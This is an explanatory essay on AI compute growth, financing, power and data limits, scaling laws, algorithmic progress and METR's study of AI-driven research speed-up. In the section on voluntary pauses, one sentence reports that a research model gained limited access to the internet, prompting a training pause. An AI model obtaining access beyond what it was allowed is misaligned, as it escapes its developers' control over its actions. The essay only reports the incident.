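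In November 2026, Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year, compared with Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If rental prices had fallen to match, Anthropic's computing power would have grown about sixfold a year and OpenAI's about 4.5-fold.

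Recent growth was probably slower than that, because compute has become scarce. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term compute commitments, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts.

Suppose the two companies started with 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need every AI chip in the world by about the middle of 2029. If the world total instead tripled every year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, they would have about 80% of it after five years.

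A developer can also devote more of its own chips to one run. Astra's 100,000 GPUs had the peak speed of about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the pretraining run needed about 15% of that. But chips that serve users can't train a new model at the same time. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, a smaller share than the year before. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

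When neither share can rise further, training compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. At the current rate, that would be half as fast as the fivefold trend.

### Who pays for the chips

Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry's investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. The big cloud companies can no longer pay for much more growth out of their earnings. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

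So far, lenders have filled the gap. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, and the unbacked part pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion is paying for five data centres, and Google is backing the rent.

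These loans depend on AI companies continuing to grow. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic still lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion. Its compute bill was well below revenue, so other costs must explain most of the loss, although *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes it largely to computing costs.

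Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years. About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, an average of only about $107 billion a year. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year from its current annual rate of $40 billion, it would reach $160 billion after one year and $640 billion after two.

The Information already describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing an estimate that data centres could need almost $7 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI's evidence on Anthropic's loans makes a more convincing case against this for the next year or two, but raising enough capital is a real problem in the longer term. Once developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, growing their compute fourfold a year would require total investment to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would have to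 exceed $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

### Construction and electricity

Bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimated how long developers must wait for compute at different levels of investment:

| Investment by one developer | Main task | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting GPUs | almost none |
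| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the length of a project. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they wait to see what one stage earns before funding the next, and longer projects lengthen that wait. Epoch AI estimated that this would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

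The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI started from OpenAI's compute spending growing 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI has since planned to triple it in 2026, to about $50 billion. Some projects are also built much faster than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a gigawatt site typically takes about two years.

The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The largest in November 2026, Colossus 2, had the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Two more doublings would bring the largest site to 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have only 3.7 million by then. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the growth of single sites will slow. Developers can get around this limit by training across several sites.

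In *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper written with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. At the end of 2025, the data centres OpenAI rented had a total capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts, which would be enough for a run in Epoch AI's range if the company could spare most of it from other work.

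### Running out of text

A common rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its data is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Since training compute is about $6ND$, the amount of text must then grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, the text must grow 2.2-fold each year. Under this rule, a run of Astra's size would use about 56 trillion tokens, and a run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP would use about 820 trillion.

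The essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text will run out around 2027 to 2029, at about the same time as compute growth slows. Training compute would then grow only a third or a quarter as fast, so repeating the expansion of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

Developers who run short of text can still do larger training runs by repeating text, generating more with models, or spending the compute on reinforcement learning. But the shortage could make larger runs less worthwhile, and the essay argues that current reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the model already has.

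### What communication between chips allows

Even with unlimited money, power and text, a developer could do only a limited amount of training in a fixed time. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated the limits for a three-month run.

The steps of a run must happen one after another, and so must the layers within each step. More chips make each multiplication faster, but starting it and exchanging the results still takes a minimum time, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put at 9 microseconds. Their simplified model has 100 layers, each with two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass that must wait for one another. A step therefore takes at least

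$$4 \times 100 \times 9\ \mu\text{s} = 3.6\ \text{milliseconds}$$

A three-month run has time for about 2.2 billion such steps. The critical batch size limits how many tokens each step can usefully process. At 4 million tokens per step, the run could process about $8.7\times10^{15}$ tokens, enough to train a model with $4.4\times10^{14}$ parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. By the $6ND$ formula, this run would use about $2\times10^{31}$ FLOP, and adding chips could not raise that total.

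Training becomes inefficient long before that point. As more chips split each training step, each chip multiplies smaller matrices. Smaller matrices need less arithmetic per byte moved, so the chips eventually spend much of their time waiting for data.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated when this would push utilisation below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. They also tried hypothetical improvements to the H100. These are the thresholds for models without experts:

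| Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A100 | $3\times10^{28}$ |
| H100 | $2\times10^{28}$ |
| H100 with a tenth of the delay | $1\times10^{29}$ |
| H100 with NVLink between all chips | $4\times10^{29}$ |
| H100 with both improvements | $5\times10^{31}$ |

The H100 reaches its threshold sooner than the A100 because NVIDIA increased arithmetic speed more than connection speed. The H100's threshold is 21 times Astra's estimated compute. Record training compute would reach it in the summer of 2028 if it grows fivefold a year, or in early 2029 if it grows 3.6-fold a year.

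Newer hardware probably moves this threshold beyond 2030. The simulations did not cover NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In the paper's simplified formula, linking 72 GPUs by NVLink instead of 8 raises the threshold by a factor of $9^2$, and running at about 2.5 times the H100's speed lowers it by a factor of $2.5^2$. Together, these changes raise the threshold about 13-fold, to roughly $2.5\times10^{29}$ FLOP. This assumes that memory speed rises along with arithmetic speed and that the links between racks are no faster than before. The estimate is crude because small errors in the inputs have large effects on the result.

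Batch size matters even more, because doubling it quadruples the compute limit. The run can then process twice as many tokens in the same time and so train a model twice as large. Meta already used batches of 16 million tokens for Llama 3 405B, four times the size assumed here. Using batches that large here would raise the limit 16-fold. Extending the run from three months to 8.6 would raise it another eightfold.

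Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. When they used the cube root, based on results from DeepSeek, the H100's threshold rose to $3\times10^{33}$ FLOP. Later experiments found that the critical batch size grows with about the square root of the amount of data, which implies that it grows with roughly the fourth root of compute.

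Cost is likely to be the first limit on the growth of training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a training run of $10^{30}$ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined how power, chips, data and communication delays might limit training compute. It concluded that compute could keep growing about fourfold a year, making runs of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP feasible by 2030. If that figure is for the middle of 2030, the same growth rate implies about $10^{27}$ FLOP in September 2026, almost exactly Astra's estimated total. The largest runs are therefore in line with the forecast, though Astra would be behind by about a factor of two if the figure is for the start of 2030, or ahead by about the same factor if it is for the end.

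The record for training compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of 2030, faster than the threefold annual growth since GPT-4. At threefold a year, it would reach that level in the middle of 2031.

The table shows what a run of that size would need if it lasted 8.6 months in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| | Run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP | For comparison |
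|---|---|---|
| Chips | equivalent of 22 million H100s | 1.5 million in Colossus 2 |
| Power, at Colossus 2's efficiency | about 15 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts for all of OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
| Up-front cost, at $38 billion per gigawatt | about $560 billion | about $1 trillion a year for the whole industry |
| Text, at 20 tokens per parameter | 820 trillion tokens | 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 405B |

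The number of chips looks manageable. Developers and cloud companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the run would need only 3% of it by the end of 2029. The cost would fall to about $170 billion if performance per dollar kept rising 1.49-fold a year for three years. That is close to the $200 billion that Epoch AI projects the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will cost, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Text looks like the hardest requirement to meet, so a run this large would probably rely heavily on generated data.

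Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later reached a similar conclusion about the decade as a whole. It named a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

### Pauses by choice

Developers can also choose to pause. OpenAI's safety rules commit it to pausing development when a model reaches the "Critical" risk level, and GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level, for cybersecurity. The newsletter Last Week in AI reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back two weeks of reinforcement learning and its largest planned training run. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused again from September 20 to October 1, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

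The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A 25-day delay lowers the record for training compute on any given date by about a tenth when the trend is fivefold growth a year. The effect may be smaller because chips continue to arrive during a pause and the next run can use them.

An agreement among several developers could have a larger effect. If all of them delayed by six months, the largest training run would use less than half the compute that the fivefold annual trend predicts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination to slow frontier development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies divide their compute, which could help outsiders check whether they keep to such an agreement.

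## How much capability more compute buys

A training run of $2\times10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030 would use about 200 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. Formulas called scaling laws predict fairly precisely how well such a model would guess the next token. Its abilities are much harder to predict, partly because training methods have improved while compute has grown.

### Loss, parameters and data

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls as a power of its size, its training data and its training compute. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the number of layers mattered little. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then fitted one formula to more than 400 training runs:

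$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss of a perfect model, which is above zero because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. More compute can shrink these two terms, but not $E$.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recalculated the constants and got

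$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives $1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075$, or about 1.974. The table shows the effect of successive tenfold increases in compute, split equally between parameters and tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the minimum | Total loss |
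|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.9\times10^{23}$ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| $5.9\times10^{24}$ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| $5.9\times10^{25}$ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| $5.9\times10^{26}$ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the minimum, and halving that excess takes about 50 times as much compute. The total loss changes much less. The first tenfold increase lowers it by 2.7%, which raises the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 14.6%. All four rows are extrapolations, because the largest models behind the formula had about 16 billion parameters.

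### How Chinchilla corrected the earlier law

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most additional compute to train bigger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should each grow about 3.2-fold. With a thousand times the compute, the model would be about 170 times as large under Kaplan's rule and 32 times as large under Hoffmann's.

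Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the difference partly on the learning rate. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. This made shorter runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules, which Hoffmann and colleagues thought contributed to the preference for large models. Many of the earlier study's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, too few to show a slight bend in the trend. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that later researchers also blamed the small models, as well as the uncounted embedding parameters and the use of a warm-up (the early period in which the learning rate rises) of the same length for every run.

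Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, but it had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects.

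The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from this work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is best only for minimising the loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, and Meta used 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 405B.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published did not fit their data well. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the measurements from the positions and colours of dots in a chart. The published formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the recalculated formula and the original team's other two methods give about 20. One of the original authors traced the error to the fitting software, which had stopped too early because it averaged errors over the runs instead of adding them. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The correction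 raises the minimum loss from 1.69 to 1.82, so compute can remove less of a model's loss than the published formula implied.

Other formulas may fit better than Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that had about a third of the error when both were extrapolated to larger models in one set of runs, but it was hardly better far from the fitted data.

### Why loss is a poor guide to skill

By the recalculated formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only 1.3% lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla averaged 65.1% on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, compared with Gopher's 54.4%, though it did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 tasks. Nobody could have predicted those results from the difference in loss.

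The loss is an average over all tokens, so a token in the answer to a hard calculation counts no more than a comma. Many tasks also need a long series of correct steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of getting ten in a row right from 35% to 60%. Training after pretraining can also add skills without changing the pretraining loss, as the scores of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet suggest.

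### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single tests are not much better for following progress over several years. A hard test gives every early model a score near zero, and an easy one gives every later model a score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that model $m$'s score on test $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

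$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The software finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that were never scored on the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2.2 and a steepness of 4, GPT-4o would score 15% and GPT-5 would score 86%. On a test with a difficulty of 0 and the same steepness, both would score over 99.9%, so their scores would barely differ.

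The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 takes 17 months to cover at the faster rate and more than three years at the slower one.

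A single score for overall capability doesn't show how a model's strengths vary by task. Claude models, for example, do better on a coding test than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a test that uses images. Developers may also train specifically for well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

The index allows a rough estimate of how much capability more compute adds. Ho, Denain and colleagues studied three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. Within a generation, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. Their figures imply that ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units on average, which is a bit less than half the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5, or very roughly 10 points on the published index. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that growth would contribute about 7 of the 14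 points.

### Algorithmic progress

The other 7 points would have to come from better methods. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach a given performance. Most estimates also include gains from better training data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the factor by which this requirement has fallen. If compute grows fivefold in a year and new methods cut the compute needed to a third, effective compute grows 15-fold.

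The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data count for more each year:

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{nt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{dt})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time in years, and $n$ and $d$ are the rates of improvement. The formula omits $E$ because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely. Effective compute grows at the rate $n + d$. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That compounds to a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. But no comparison in the data showed a gain nearly that large, and the formula assumes that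 a new method helps small and large models equally.

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption by removing modern improvements from small Transformers and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the design that preceded the Transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

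The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Suppose a new design is ten times as efficient as the old one at $10^{17}$ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, it is 320 times as efficient. A study of successive large models would then find steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody had invented anything since the new design. A lab that stayed at $10^{17}$ FLOP would get only the original tenfold gain.

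Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 compute levels and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. They attribute 352-fold to the switch to Transformers and 3.7-fold to Chinchilla's better balance of parameters and data. Both changes are worth more at larger scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms. The result also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

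These are long extrapolations. The largest LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude less than the models in the estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless treats the dependence on scale as settled, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them.

Much of the progress may also come from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP per run. Newer data alone gave a 12-fold gain, and newer designs alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han warn that clean data may matter less to large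 models, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible.

### Catching up is faster

The highest estimates instead measure how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. An analysis from December 2025 tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had been enough to reach each of a series of capability levels. The median rate of improvement was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

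This method is very sensitive to individual models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over 12 months, that would be a gain of $5^{12}$, or 244 million-fold, a year. More likely, xAI used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI.

Followers can also train on the output of a stronger model, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A 60-fold rate may therefore fairly describe how quickly others can reproduce a capability, but it greatly overstates how much further the leading developer can get with the same chips.

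### Why released models can't settle it

Even at the frontier, compute and methods improved together, so the history of released models can't easily separate their effects. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year while compute grows fivefold. All of these explanations fit equally well:

| Points from ten times the compute | Points a year from compute | Points a year from methods | Implied algorithmic progress per year |
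|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 126-fold |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 5-fold |
| 15 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.7-fold |
| 20 | 14 | 0 | none |

Researchers need some other way to find the number in the first column. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated it from the Llama models and got an average gain from methods of about sixfold a year. But their estimate was fivefold for the original Llama, fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. Including statistical uncertainty, the range was from 1 to 50.

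Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues relied on models released at around the same time with different amounts of compute. That works only if the models' developers had equally good methods, which they clearly did not. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, or raise it considerably.

Experiments avoid the problem because researchers can change one thing at a time, but they can afford only small models. Most of the estimates also leave out much of the progress in reinforcement learning, for which little compute data is public. Anson Ho's personal guess, which includes it, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. A range that wide seems about right. The experiments and the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that the figure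 for pretraining alone is near the lower end.

### Does pretraining still pay?

By 2025, many people in the industry thought that larger pretraining runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. GPT-4.5 disappointed, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Transformer reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The slower improvement of models without reasoning training also supports this view, as does the Chinchilla formula, in which three successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023.

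The steps were also shrinking in the years when scaling seemed to work best, because the same formula applied then. At least among the Llama models, each tenfold increase in compute raises capability, as measured by the index, by a similar amount, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

The models of 2025 also had problems of their own. OpenAI was short of chips, and reasoning training was a cheaper way to improve its models than more pretraining. Some observers thought Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had made. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expected pretraining to grow again once the easy gains from reasoning had run out. Josh You of Epoch AI did not expect a pretraining run of $10^{27}$ FLOP before 2027.

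OpenAI nearly reached that level in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, if Epoch AI's estimate of the model's total training compute is right. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend on its own version of the capabilities index. Anthropic attributes the gain to advances by its researchers but has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell how much a larger pretraining run contributed.

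OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to pretrain Astra, so it presumably expected a substantial benefit. But reinforcement learning and training methods also changed, so Astra's results don't show how much the extra pretraining helped. Measuring that would require comparing two models of different sizes with the same pretraining methods and the same reinforcement learning. No leading developer appears to have published such a comparison for its 2026 models.

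## What compute growth implies for the pace of AI progress

Nobody can yet separate the effects of compute and better methods very precisely, so any forecast of the effects of slower compute growth has to start from assumptions. Suppose training compute is growing fivefold a year and algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and that compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the chip supply.

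| | Compute | Methods | Effective compute | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| Only compute slows | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 3.4 years |
| Methods slow in proportion | 2.5× | 1.9× | 4.7× | 4.5 years |

Progress, measured in orders of magnitude per year, is 26% slower in the second row and 43% slower in the third. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises in line with the logarithm of effective compute, its growth would fall from 14 points a year to about 10 in the second row and 8 in the third. With tenfold algorithmic progress, which is well within the range of estimates, the slowdown in the second row would shrink to 18%, but the slowdown in the third would stay at 43%. So whether better methods themselves depend on compute makes a large difference to the pace of progress.

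### Why methods might slow down too

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they do. They forecast the "time horizon" of AI agents, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The model describes algorithmic progress as

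$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}\,E^{\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of the methods and $E$ is the compute spent on experiments. A larger $\beta$ means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger $\lambda$ means that extra experiments help more. Dividing by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. It can stay constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

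$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth rate of } E$$

If fivefold annual growth in experimental compute has produced threefold annual algorithmic progress, $\lambda/\beta$ is $\ln 3/\ln 5$, or about 0.68. If experimental compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead, methods would improve by a factor of $2.5^{0.68}$, or about 1.9, each year, as in the table's last row.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members used similar methods but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the assumed link between training compute and time horizon, but it doesn't test the more controversial assumption that research depends only on compute, with no separate contribution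 from labour.

OpenAI's own spending forecast has compute growth slowing around 2028. Under that forecast, the model projects that agents would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

Those dates should probably be earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis of METR's updated data, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Compute growth did not speed up nearly as much, so the ratio between the two has not stayed fixed. The analysis predicts that growth in time horizons will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. If the speedup is temporary, the basic argument about slowdowns would still hold.

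### Most research compute goes into experiments

The distinction between $E$ and training compute matters because final training runs are a small part of what developers spend on research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share for three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

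| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because it depends heavily on the cost of one video model, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. These figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual FLOP because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

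A developer that runs short of chips can protect its largest training run to some extent by giving it a larger share of the compute budget. Raising that share from 10% to 20% doubles the run's compute and cuts the compute for everything else by only 11%. The record for training compute could therefore keep growing for a while after growth in total research compute had slowed, but this would leave less compute for the search for better methods.

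### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Research compute is also central to a dispute about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

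METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

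Unreleased internal models make it harder to believe that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. One could still argue this from public models alone, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

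Readers can't check the 80%, though they can see how fragile the 1.9 is. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said this information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

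### How productive researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. She works at METR but was not part of the study.

At the growth rates given at the start of this section, doubling the pace means effective compute grows 225-fold a year ($15^2$) instead of 15-fold. If training compute still grows fivefold, methods have to contribute a factor of 45, which on a logarithmic scale is 3.5 times as fast as threefold growth. Cotra uses slightly different assumptions and gets 2.5 to 3 times, but works with a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's role.

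Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute keeps growing along its previous trend, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a 2- to 3-fold speed-up requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate of the required increase to tenfold.

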